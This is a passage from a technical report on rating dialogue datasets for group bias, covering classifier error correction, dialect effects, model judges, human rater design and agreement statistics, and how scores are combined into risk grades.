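False alarms also make datasets look more alike than they are. A second dataset with twice as much biased content, 1%, would score 2.78% with the same classifier, compared with 2.39% for the first. A buyer comparing these scores would probably think the two datasets were almost equally biased.

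The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If the false-alarm rate were 1.9% instead of 2%, the formula would give a prevalence of 0.63%, and at 2.1% it would give 0.37%, so an error of a tenth of a percentage point changes the estimate by about a quarter. Measuring a 2% false-alarm rate that precisely, with 95% confidence, would require checking about 75,000 unbiased utterances by hand.

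Borrowing the error rates from a tool's published test is no solution. In their 2017 test, Davidson and colleagues found that the classifier labelled about 2% of innocuous tweets as hate speech. Yet it labelled only 0.63% of Henderson and colleagues' whole Twitter dataset that way. Putting the published rates into the formula gives

$$\frac{0.0063-0.02}{0.61-0.02} \approx -0.023,$$

or a prevalence of minus 2.3%, which is impossible. The likely explanation is that every tweet in the original test contained a term from Hatebase. Ordinary conversation contains far fewer such terms and so gives the classifier fewer chances to go wrong. The detection rate may be different too, so both rates have to come from the dataset under examination.

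By the same reasoning, the table of four datasets supports a comparison between Reddit politics and Ubuntu, because moderate errors could hardly produce such a wide gap. It doesn't support one between Twitter (0.63%) and film dialogue (0.66%), since a small difference in false alarms could easily account for that gap.

### Dialect

A classifier's false-alarm rate may also depend on who is writing. The most thoroughly studied case is African American English, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar.

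*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in several widely used hate-speech datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets learned the association and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American. When the researchers told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so the classifiers had learned part of the error from people.

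Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained a simple classifier on each of five labelled Twitter datasets. They then ran the classifiers on 1.1 million tweets from users whose language was typical of black Americans and 14.5 million from users whose language was typical of white Americans. An earlier statistical model had made this division using census data on where the tweets came from. All five classifiers put black-aligned tweets into at least one negative category more often than white-aligned ones. The one trained on the 2017 tweets labelled 4.9% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech, compared with 1.9% of white-aligned ones. For offensive language, the figures were 17.3% and 6.5%.

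Davidson and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. Nobody had labelled the millions of tweets for abuse, so the two groups might really differ in how often they use abusive language. If the groups did differ in racist content, the researchers expected black Americans to post less of it, since they are more often its targets.

They also repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same word. For a reclaimed spelling of a racial slur, the classifier trained on the 2017 tweets labelled 64.5% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech and 57.8% of black-aligned ones. For a common sexist insult, the classifier trained on the largest dataset still labelled 7.4% of black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of white-aligned ones. Differences in vocabulary therefore seem to explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

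Word lists probably helped cause the problem. Speakers of African American English used some Hatebase terms more often than other people, so a search for those terms collected a disproportionate number of their tweets. Annotators then labelled many of those tweets offensive.

Recent work finds the same error in tools still in use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a popular toxicity classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. These are ratios of average scores, so the difference in how many utterances are flagged would depend on the user's threshold.

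Large language models are also sensitive to dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on 17,479 tweets, each paired with a translation into standard American English. The models labeled each text as positive, negative or neutral. Depending on the model, the two labels differed in 15% to 53% of pairs.

Some translations may have changed the meaning, but that seems to explain little of the difference, at least for Gemma 3, the most consistent model. Its disagreement rate fell only from 15.1% to 13.4% when the researchers compared only pairs with more reliable translations. The result shows that a model's sentiment rating can change with the dialect alone, but it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for bias, because sentiment isn't hate speech.

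The same problem occurs in other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on hateful statements and harmless ones that resemble them. It measured how well each system ranked the hateful statements above the harmless ones, and compared this with the accuracy of individual native speakers. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

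Sabadin and colleagues also point out that a system can look fairest in the language it handles worst if the evaluation counts only false alarms. A classifier that can't process a language may flag nothing in it, which produces no false alarms but misses all the abuse. Anyone scoring a multilingual dataset therefore needs the rates of both false alarms and missed abuse for each language.

Dialect error affects a dataset's rating even if no utterances are deleted. Suppose two datasets each contain 0.5% hate speech, and a classifier detects 80% of it in both. If the false-alarm rate is 2% for the dialect in one dataset and 4% for the dialect in the other, their scores will be 2.39% and 4.38%, so the second will look almost twice as hateful solely because of its speakers' dialect.

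### Model judges

Changing a classifier's definition of bias usually means labelling thousands of new examples, but a developer can change a model judge's definition by rewriting its instructions. A typical prompt contains the definition, a few borderline examples, and the utterance with the turns before it. It also specifies the form of the answer, such as a label, the group targeted and the words that justify the label. The four-step scheme of Zhou and colleagues could serve as instructions almost unchanged.

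Rewriting the instructions can have side effects, as Chance and Chang's exception for reclaimed language did in ShieldGemma. A developer should therefore test every change on examples that people have already labelled.

Agreement between model judges and people can look better than it is. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten language models continued prompts about people of a given gender or race, and GPT-5.2 scored the resulting text for bias from 0 to 100. The researchers then added a second attribute to the prompts, changing a woman to a black woman, for instance, and checked whether each model's average score rose or fell. They tested four such additions, which gave 40 comparisons. People scored a sample of the same material and agreed with GPT-5.2 about the direction of the change in 35 comparisons, or 87.5%.

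But the human scores rose in 33 of the 40 comparisons, so a judge that always answered "rose" would have agreed with people 33 times, only two fewer than GPT-5.2. The researchers also had DeepSeek-V4-Pro score the same text, and it agreed with GPT-5.2 in 32 comparisons. GPT-5.2's own scores rose in 32 comparisons, so always answering "rose" would have agreed with it just as often.

Identifying the direction of bias is also easier than measuring its amount, which a dataset rating requires. On prompts about gender, before any race was added, GPT-5.2 gave continuations by Llama 3.3 70B an average score of 28.96 and those by Gemini 3 Flash 25.95. People gave them 18.54 and 28.99, reversing the order. People scored only a sample, so chance may explain some of the gap, but the ten-point difference for Llama would matter if a rating had a cut-off at 25.

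Model judges can have group biases of their own. Zhang, Wu and colleagues asked the same ten models whether short texts contained bias. They then added a person's race to texts about gender, which was meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F1 score, out of 100, was 47.1 on the original texts, 35.3 when the person was white and 64.1 when the person was black. GPT-5 mini scored 65.3, 70.0 and 80.1 on the same three versions, and Qwen3-8B scored 89.1 on all three.

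The extra word by itself doesn't seem to be the cause. In a related multiple-choice task, the researchers sometimes inserted "standing" in place of a race. Averaged over five models, F1 fell by 0.8 points with "standing" but rose by 2.5 with "white" and by 10.2 with "black". A judge with this pattern could flag an insult to a black woman and miss the same insult to a white woman, so a dataset's score would depend partly on which groups its speakers insult.

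Several of these models are old, and the ten didn't include GPT-5.2, the judge in the main experiment. The results are a reason for developers to test whatever judge they plan to use, which is easy to do with counterfactual pairs. The developer swaps the group in a few hundred utterances, runs the judge on both versions and compares the labels. Some remarks are worse about one group than another, so a difference isn't always a mistake, and a person should read the pairs whose labels differ.

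Model judges still have trouble with subtle bias. Sabadin and colleagues cite RTP-LX, a 2025 evaluation in which models judged text in 28 languages and had trouble with harm that depends on context, such as microaggressions (small everyday slights) and bias. Yet politely worded bias is what a developer would most like a model judge to find, because classifiers already catch much of the crude abuse.

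### An order of steps

An automatic scoring run combines the tools so that cheap ones cover the most text and people check the results:

1. Write down the definition of bias, and decide how much of the preceding conversation each tool will see. In assistant logs, keep users' turns and the assistant's turns apart.
2. Remove duplicates, then draw a random sample of whole conversations from each source, such as each forum or year. Don't select conversations by searching for slurs or group names, since this makes bias look more common than it is.
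3. Count words across the entire dataset. The counts show which groups people mention and which groups hardly appear.
4. Run the classifier on the sample and save its probabilities as well as its labels. Read a few hundred of the flagged utterances, sorted by their most frequent phrases, to catch errors like the one about "killing a process".
5. Give the model judge all the flagged utterances and a random selection of the rest, with the preceding turns. Test it with counterfactual pairs.
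6. Have people label one random subset of the flagged utterances and another of the unflagged ones, without seeing the tools' verdicts. Include enough text in each major dialect and language to compare error rates.
7. Correct the score, and publish it with its margin of error, the versions of the tools, the thresholds and the full instructions to the judge.

The hand-checked subsets in step 6 give a more direct correction than the formula based on detection and false-alarm rates. Let $r$ be the share of utterances that the classifier flags, $p$ the share of flagged utterances that people confirm as biased, and $m$ the share of unflagged utterances that people find to be biased. The estimated prevalence is

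$$\pi = rp + (1-r)m.$$

In the earlier example of 100,000 utterances, $r$ is 2.39%. Suppose people check 500 flagged utterances and confirm that about one in six is biased. The flagged utterances then contribute 0.40 percentage points to the estimated prevalence, give or take 0.08. If people also check 2,000 unflagged utterances and find two that are biased, that adds about 0.10 points and brings the estimate to the correct 0.5%.

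But two cases are very few, so the true contribution of the unflagged part could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.35%. After reading 2,500 utterances, the raters can say only that the prevalence is roughly between 0.3% and 0.8%. They could narrow this range by checking more of the unflagged utterances to which the classifier gave its highest probabilities, where missed cases are most likely, as long as they then weight each part of the dataset by its true size.

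## Scoring a dataset with human raters

Developers check classifiers and model judges against human ratings, so mistakes in collecting those ratings carry over into every automatic score. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes the most thoroughly documented case of people scoring conversations, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety). In the smaller of its two parts, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. In the larger, 173 people in the United States and India divided 990 conversations among themselves, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with three to five in most projects.

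DICES is better suited to studying disagreement than to estimating how common bias is. The conversations come from a collection of 8,000 in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. For the set of 350, the researchers chose equal numbers of conversations previously labeled safe and unsafe. Raters saw the whole conversation but judged only the chatbot's last reply. A developer scoring a dataset of human conversation would need ratings of every turn that a model might learn to imitate.

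### Writing the instructions

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, distinguishes prescriptive instructions, under which raters apply one definition, from descriptive ones, under which they give their own view. A prescriptive question might be "Does this reply assign a trait to someone because of their ethnicity?" and a descriptive one "Do you find this reply unfair to islanders?" If the instructions mix the two, nobody can tell later whether raters disagreed about the definition or about the reply.

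DICES raters answered 16 questions about the 350 conversations, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. Four of the questions were sub-questions on unfair bias, which the researchers explained as inciting hatred against an individual or group. That is close to the hate-speech definition, so raters could leave a polite stereotype unmarked. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". They also reported whether they understood the conversation and knew its topic. This helps because someone who doesn't recognize a slur may answer "no".

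Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question. Under this rule, longer questionnaires produce more false "unsafe" verdicts from careless answers. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" 1% of the time, independently on each question, the probability of a false verdict is $1-0.99^{16}$, or 15%, with 16 questions and 4% with the four bias questions alone. DICES includes a separate combined verdict on bias, which is the better one to use when rating a dataset for bias.

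The order of the questions also affects the ratings. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, but 39.3% when asked about offensive language first. Two datasets are comparable only if their raters answered the same questions in the same order, or in random order.

### Choosing the raters

For the set of 350, Aroyo and colleagues planned to use 120 raters, ten in each of twelve groups formed by crossing three age bands with four ethnic groups (Asian, black, Latino and white). They didn't achieve this balance. After they excluded 19 people for poor work, 104 raters remained, including 13 multiracial raters who didn't belong to any of the planned groups. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) count 12 Asian millennials among the 104 but only two white ones. A later project on AI-generated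 images, *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), filled stricter quotas, with 23 to 25 raters for each of 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity.

Which raters a dataset needs depends partly on whom its speakers talk about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared raters from the group that a text targets with raters from outside it. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did, but they rated content about black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A developer who has only outsiders' ratings therefore can't correct them by making the toxicity threshold stricter for every group.

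Recent studies differ on which other characteristics matter. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that raters' ethnicity and gender were consistent sources of polarised labels in datasets of toxic and hateful text. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 assistants, and their preferences differed most by age. On average, an assistant's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. In DICES, however, age alone made no significant difference. Choosing a favourite assistant is a different task from spotting unsafe replies, so a developer can't simply copy a list of characteristics from another study.

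Even if a developer recruits a mixed pool of raters, assigning conversations at random can leave many without a rating from a minority group. Suppose 5% of raters are islanders and each conversation gets five ratings. About 77% of conversations ($0.95^5$) will have no islander among their raters. *Who and What?* (2026) warns that many items in hate-speech datasets are rated only by majority groups. Buyers often can't check whether a dataset has this problem, because more than half the datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* don't report who the raters were.

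### Careless and tired raters

To find careless raters, Aroyo and colleagues recorded how long each person took per conversation. The median was 120 seconds, and they counted how often each rater took less than half, a third or a quarter of that. They also looked for people who gave every conversation the same label. Neither check depends on whether a rater disagreed with the majority. This matters because a filter based on disagreement would tend to remove raters from small groups.

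Researchers can also check quality while people work. Petrova and colleagues used a language model to flag one-word or copied messages and warn the participant, who was removed after three warnings. This affected fewer than 1.6% of participants.

These checks catch people who aren't trying, but even conscientious people get tired. At two minutes each, 350 conversations take almost 12 hours. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Two of the three increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, as people do when they stop thinking about each item.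 The students took about as long over tweets they disagreed on as over the rest, so speed didn't help predict disagreement.

Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on those they labelled more than a day apart. But the long gaps were mostly in the later batches, so the effect of the gap is hard to separate from that of fatigue. Students who reached the same tweet within a minute may also have been sitting together and talking. It is safer to conclude that sessions should be short, the order should be shuffled for each rater, and agreement should be reported by batch, since most of the decline was not visible in the overall figure of 0.76.

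Fatigue is a bigger problem when it affects all raters in the same way, because adding raters doesn't reduce the error. If exhaustion made every rater 5 percentage points less likely to notice bias, a hundred exhausted raters would produce the same 5-point error as ten. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that a reward model would then learn the shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet. Recording the time of each rating and the length of each session takes little effort and would let others check whether fatigue affected the ratings.

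### Measuring agreement

The share of cases in which raters agree is a poor measure on its own, because people who label almost everything "fair" will agree most of the time whether or not they can recognize bias. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

If every conversation has the same number of ratings, $D_o$ is the share of rater pairs who disagree about a conversation, averaged over conversations. $D_e$ is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset differ. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree, about 0 if they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often.

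Suppose three raters judge five conversations, and the numbers of "biased" votes are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 3. Only the fourth conversation divides them. Two of its three pairs of raters disagree, so $D_o = (2/3)/5 = 0.133$. The 15 ratings consist of 4 "biased" and 11 "fair", which gives

$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 4 \times 11}{15 \times 14} = 0.419, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.133}{0.419} = 0.68.$$

If the votes are instead 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, the raters disagree exactly as often as before, so $D_o$ is still 0.133. But with only one "biased" vote, $D_e$ is also 0.133 and alpha is 0. The raters agree in 87% of pairs both times, but in the second case there is no evidence that they can agree on what is biased. Because "biased" votes are often rare in a random sample of ordinary conversation, alpha will often be low there. A sample with plenty of suspected cases is better for measuring it.

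Alpha was low in DICES even though the sample contained many unsafe replies. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for DICES and 0.27 for a large dataset of toxic comments. Aroyo and colleagues reported that agreement varied by ethnic group. Prabhakaran and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, published the figures, which cover safety in general rather than the bias questions alone.

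| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Alpha with all other raters | Average share choosing the group's most popular answer | Alpha between the group's most popular answer and the others' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 67.5% | 0.740 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 70.5% | 0.796 |
| Latino | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 71.6% | 0.747 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 66.1% | 0.592 |
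| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 74.4% | 0.552 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 83.5% | 0.446 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 63.3% | 0.543 |

White raters agreed with one another more than raters in any other ethnic group did, but they agreed the least with raters outside their group. White men account for much of this. They chose "safe" over "unsafe" by almost three to one, compared with about two to one among all raters. A developer who had recruited only white men would have seen unusually high agreement and might have mistaken it for a sign that the ratings were good.

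Some of these differences could be due to chance, so Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the raters' demographic details and recalculated the statistics. White raters' unusual answers and white men's tendency to cluster around one answer remained significant after a correction for the number of tests, but none of the differences in alpha within groups did. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement* also found that raters' demographics were only weakly related to their ratings in DICES. Most of the disagreement in that dataset is between individuals, and a smaller part is between demographic groups.

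### Combining the votes

Suppose 20 raters, four of them islanders, judge two conversations about islanders:

| | Conversation A | Conversation B |
|---|---|---|
| Islanders who call it biased | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Others who call it biased | 3 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| All raters who call it biased | 6 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Majority vote | Fair | Fair |
| Worst-group share | 75% | 31% |

By majority vote, both conversations are fair, although most of the islanders call A biased. The full distribution of votes shows that people disagreed, but it is also the same for both conversations, at 30% "biased" and 70% "fair". The worst-group share, the highest share of "biased" votes in any group, differs between them. A developer could get the same information by publishing the distribution for each group.

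Worst-group share can mislead when groups are small, because it uses the most extreme group's result and small groups produce extreme results by chance. If there are five groups of four raters, and each rater has a 30% chance of saying "biased", then in about 35% of conversations at least one group will have 75% or more of its raters say "biased". With ten raters per group, this falls below 1%. A developer who uses this measure therefore needs about ten raters from each group on every conversation.

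Majority vote is still the usual way to settle disagreements between raters. *Web(er) of Hate* counts 48 datasets that use a simple majority, 27 that bring in extra annotators and 9 that discard disputed items. Discarding disputed items makes a dataset's labels look cleaner because it hides the raters' disagreement.

### Is disagreement error or information?

The traditional view is that disagreement among raters is error and should be averaged out. Raters misread, get tired and misapply definitions, and these mistakes tend to cancel out over many votes. If the instructions are prescriptive, a rater who ignores the definition is wrong, even if sincere. Buyers also need an overall judgment, which 20 separate votes on each conversation don't provide.

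On the other view, disagreement is information about who is affected. If 2,000 people in the same proportions rated conversation A, they would give a more precise estimate of the same 30%. The majority would be just as sure that A is fair, and most islanders would still disagree. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) notes growing calls for datasets to include the raw votes, but adds that some disagreement comes from lapses in attention and that researchers need ways to distinguish it from the informative kind.

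One way to tell noise from real differences of view is to have raters judge some conversations again a week later. If they contradict themselves almost as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their answers and the disagreement follows group lines, averaging would hide a real difference. Scoring raters by how well they match the crowd is less convincing. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) found that among people to whom religion is important, higher scores corresponded least to severity as the whole crowd judged it. They may rate less carefully, or they may care about different things.

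Both views can be right about the same dataset, depending on the question. In DICES, in-house safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts rated 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority rated them safe, and 4% safe when the majority rated them unsafe. These experts write the rating guidelines, so they are better judges than the crowd of whether a reply breaks a policy, but not of whether islanders would find it insulting.

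A developer should therefore keep every vote, record the rater's group, replace the rater's name with a code, and publish the majority verdict alongside each group's vote shares. The developer can then send conversations like A to someone to read.

### How many raters?

Several recent studies conclude that three to five ratings per item are too few. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated ratings for two models, one slightly worse than the other, and checked whether a statistical test would detect the difference. For many common measures, even five to ten ratings per item weren't enough. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that a total of about 1,000 ratings could be enough, though almost always with more than ten per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*,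 recommend adding items to compare models by majority vote and adding raters to capture the range of opinion.

These simulations treated every rating as if it came from a different person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead tracked which rater gave which answers, and found that they needed more ratings per conversation. The worse model in their main test had 30% of its answers randomly altered. To detect this by comparing average answers on DICES, the best design used 100 ratings for each of ten conversations, up from 40 each when raters' identities were ignored. Comparing majority votes took 5,000 ratings, at 40 per conversation. When the researchers altered only 20% of the answers, comparing majority votes didn't reveal the difference even with 50,000 ratings. The figures for DICES aren't a general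 rule, because on a dataset of social media comments, one rating per comment worked best for majority votes.

All these studies ask whether one model is better than another. Someone rating a dataset usually wants to know how common bias is, and for that the advice is different. Suppose $N$ conversations get $K$ ratings each, from $R$ different people who share the work equally. The variance of the average share of "biased" votes is then approximately

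$$\frac{v_c}{N} + \frac{v_s}{R} + \frac{v_e}{NK},$$

where $v_c$ measures how much conversations differ, $v_s$ how much raters differ in strictness, and $v_e$ everything else. The standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is the square root of this. With $v_c = 0.04$, $v_s = 0.01$ and $v_e = 0.16$, which would give an alpha of about 0.19, three ways of spending 1,000 ratings compare as follows:

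| Conversations | Ratings per conversation | Different raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 6.5 percentage points |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 4.9 percentage points |
| 200 | 5 | 100 | 2.1 percentage points |

Five ratings per conversation are enough to estimate how common bias is in a dataset, as long as the same five people don't rate every conversation. If they do, most of the error comes from how strict those five are, and rating more conversations would hardly reduce it.

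Preference labeling requires more comparisons when the question is about fairness. When Petrova and colleagues asked which of two assistants did better on trust, ethics and safety, 65% of answers were ties, compared with 10% when they asked which was better overall. At those rates, 1,000 comparisons would yield about 350 answers that weren't ties on the first question and 900 on the second.

The recent work therefore changes the advice for judging individual conversations but not for estimating prevalence. A developer can do both in two passes. In the first, about a hundred people from a balanced pool rate 200 conversations, with five ratings per conversation. If bias is rare, the 200 should include many that the automatic tools flagged, weighted back to their true share of the dataset. In the second pass, ten people from each of five groups all rate the 50 conversations that most divided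 the first raters or that concern the groups most often targeted. At two minutes a rating, the two passes take about 117 hours, or £1,050 at the £9 an hour that Petrova and colleagues paid. Having 104 people each rate 350 conversations, as in DICES, would take about 1,200 hours.

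## Turning scores into a rating

Scoring a dataset produces several numbers, but a buyer usually wants one grade. Someone has to choose the cut-offs between low, medium and high, and decide how to combine good scores on some issues with bad scores on others.

In *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings*, Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues (2020) proposed a complete method for turning scores into a rating and tried it on four dialogue datasets. They imagined the rater as a neutral party that can't modify the chatbot or see its training data. In their experiments, they used the datasets in place of the chatbots' conversations.

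### From four scores to one grade

The method covers four issues: bias, abusive language, information leakage (whether the chatbot reveals one user's information to others) and complexity (whether its language is too difficult for the user). It has five steps:

1. Score each issue with a separate tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, a score below 0.33 means low risk, 0.33 to 0.67 medium and anything above that high.
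2. Ask users to rank the issues by importance, or assign them to a ready-made profile such as "privacy-oriented".
3. If users gave individual rankings, merge those of similar users with a voting rule. Srivastava and colleagues used profiles and skipped this step.
4. Combine the four grades into one, giving more weight to the issues that the user ranked higher.
5. Repeat the procedure with other models, training data or users, and report whether the grade changes.

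In step 4, each issue casts votes for its own grade. If there are $k$ issues, the issue ranked $r$ casts $k-r$ votes, so the total for a grade $g$ is

$$S(g) = \sum_{i:\,g_i=g} (k-r_i).$$

The grade with the most votes wins. Srivastava and colleagues give this example, in which the user cares most about bias:

| Issue | Rank | Grade | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1 | Low | 3 |
| Abusive language | 2 | Medium | 2 |
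| Complexity | 3 | Medium | 1 |
| Information leakage | 4 | High | 0 |

Low and medium have three votes each, and high has none. An optimistic tie rule would give a rating of low, but the researchers chose a pessimistic rule, so the chatbot's overall risk is medium.

### Results on four service datasets

The datasets were 3,318 Ubuntu support conversations, 25,499 insurance questions answered by professionals, 3,600 conversations with a company's human resources (HR) chatbot, and 2,118 conversations with a simulated restaurant-booking agent.

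The researchers measured bias with Hutto's program for slanted wording, converting its 0–3 scale to 0–1. They measured abuse with the 2017 classifier by Davidson and colleagues, counting hate speech as 1 and offensive language as 0.5, then averaging over all utterances. The complexity tool measures how specialised the vocabulary is and how the conversation is structured. To measure leakage, they added ten secrets to the data, trained a small model on it and counted the passes through the data before the model output more than half of them.

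| Dataset | Bias | Abusive language | Complexity | Information leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | 0.063, low | 0.0015, low | 0.407, medium | 0.5, medium |
| Insurance | 0.119, low | 0.0002, low | 0.894, high | 0, low |
| HR | 0.050, low | 0.0013, low | 0.423, medium | 1, high |
| Restaurant | 0.031, low | 0, low | 0.518, medium | 1, high |

All four datasets have a low grade for bias, but this is weak evidence about how they treat groups. The Ubuntu remark "Mint seems better", which compares operating systems, got the maximum bias score of 1. So did a customer's question about which company has the best retirement plan. The abuse classifier gave 0.5 to an HR query with "how" mistyped as "hoe".

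The leakage scores are also doubtful. The researchers couldn't run the test on Ubuntu, where several people often talk at once, so they assigned it 0.5 as a precaution. For the other datasets, they gave a score of 0 if the model revealed the secrets within 15 passes and 1 if it took more than 30. That seems backwards, since a model that takes longer to learn a secret should be safer. Unless the paper describes the scale wrongly, the insurance dataset, which was scored as the safest of the three for privacy, is the riskiest.

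Srivastava and colleagues then defined four user profiles:

| Profile | Issues, most important first |
|---|---|
| Conversation style (such as seniors and non-native speakers) | Complexity, abuse, bias, leakage |
| Fairness | Bias, complexity, abuse, leakage |
| Privacy | Leakage, abuse, bias, complexity |
| Abusive language (such as children) | Abuse, complexity, bias, leakage |

To check the profiles, the researchers surveyed 20 people: five researchers, one practitioner, two regular chatbot users and 12 casual ones. For each profile, people accepted the proposed order of issues or wrote a different one. The answers were combined by Borda count, which gives an issue more points the higher each person ranks it, and the result matched the proposed order for all four profiles. This is modest support for the profiles, because the respondents had seen the proposed orders before answering and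 were judging what groups such as children would want. Many also suggested adding accuracy and usefulness as issues.

The table below shows the published overall grades. Where the voting rule gives a different grade, that grade is in brackets.

| Dataset | Conversation style | Fairness | Privacy | Abusive language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | Low (medium) | Low | Medium | Low |
| Insurance | Medium (high) | Low | Low | Low |
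| HR | Low (medium) | Low | High | Low |
| Restaurant | Medium | Low | High | Low |

The voting rule reproduces 13 of the 16 grades. Srivastava and colleagues write that they combined the raw scores for this table, but don't give the formula. A weighted average with the same weights doesn't reproduce the table either. For privacy-oriented users, for instance, it gives the HR dataset 0.51, which is medium, while the published grade is high. Anyone who publishes a rating should include enough detail for a buyer to recompute it.

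The researchers classed the chatbots as "user-sensitive" because the grades changed with the profile. They define the term to mean that users can sway a chatbot into biased behaviour over time. But changing the profile changes only the weights, and the utterances stay the same. To test for user sensitivity, they would have had to let different people talk to a chatbot and then score its replies again.

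### Why a high risk can disappear

The issue a user ranks last has a weight of zero, so its grade doesn't affect the overall grade. In the worked example, the overall grade would be medium whether leakage was low, medium or high. A user who ranked bias last would get the same overall grade for a courteous dataset and for one full of racial abuse, if the datasets' other grades were the same.

An issue with some weight may still not affect the overall grade. With four issues, the top-ranked issue has three votes, as many as the next two combined. The overall grade is therefore the top issue's grade, unless the second and third issues share a worse one. Suppose a fairness-oriented user is considering a chatbot with low bias, medium complexity and a high risk of abusive language. Low gets three votes, medium two and high one, so the chatbot's overall risk is low.

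Changing the weights from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 3, 2 and 1 would make every issue count, but this chatbot would still be rated low-risk overall, even if it also had a high risk of leakage. A limit works better, such as a rule that any chatbot with a high risk on at least one issue is rated at least medium-risk overall.

Someone rating a dataset only for group bias can avoid the problem by keeping the bias score separate from complexity and leakage, since easy vocabulary doesn't make a dataset's bias more acceptable.

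### Why averages and equal thirds hide bias

The cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67 are a bigger problem for rating bias, because the scores they divide are averages over all utterances. Henderson and colleagues' Twitter dataset averaged 0.155 out of 3 for slanted wording, about 5% of the range. Equal thirds would give it a low grade, even though their classifier flagged 31,122 utterances as hate speech. The most slanted of their four datasets, film dialogue, scored only 0.162, so all four would get the same grade.

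The abuse score has the same weakness. If a dataset contained no merely offensive language, a third of all its utterances would have to be hate speech before its grade rose to medium. Reddit politics, with 2.38% hate speech and 4.50% offensive language, would score

$$0.0238 + 0.5 \times 0.0450 = 0.046,$$

which is far below the cut-off. Even the tweets that Davidson and colleagues found by searching for hateful terms would be only medium. With 5% hate speech and 76% offensive language, they score 0.43.

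Dividing the score range into equal thirds also hides differences that the tools measured. The insurance dataset's average bias score was almost four times the restaurant dataset's, yet both were rated low. Scores for individual utterances in the insurance dataset varied widely, with a standard deviation (0.146) larger than the average (0.119).

It would be better to apply the cut-offs to the prevalence of group bias. Suppose, for example, that low means less than 0.1%, medium 0.1% to 1%, and high more than 1%. If the hate-speech rates measured by Henderson and colleagues were correct, Ubuntu (0.01%) would be low, Twitter (0.63%) medium, and Reddit politics (2.38%) high. The rates need correcting for false alarms before they are graded, and if the margin of error crosses a cut-off, the rating should include both grades, such as "low to medium".

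These cut-offs are still somewhat arbitrary. A buyer who wants dialogue for a children's toy might reasonably demand a stricter limit than one collecting examples for a hate-speech detector. Whoever assigns the rating should therefore choose the cut-offs for a stated use and publish them before seeing the scores.

Scores from different studies may not be comparable even if they come from the same program. Henderson and colleagues gave Ubuntu 0.068 out of 3, or 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Srivastava and colleagues gave it 0.063. The teams used different selections of the logs and may have used different versions of the program or rescaled its output differently. A buyer should compare two sellers' scores only if the same person ran the program on both datasets.

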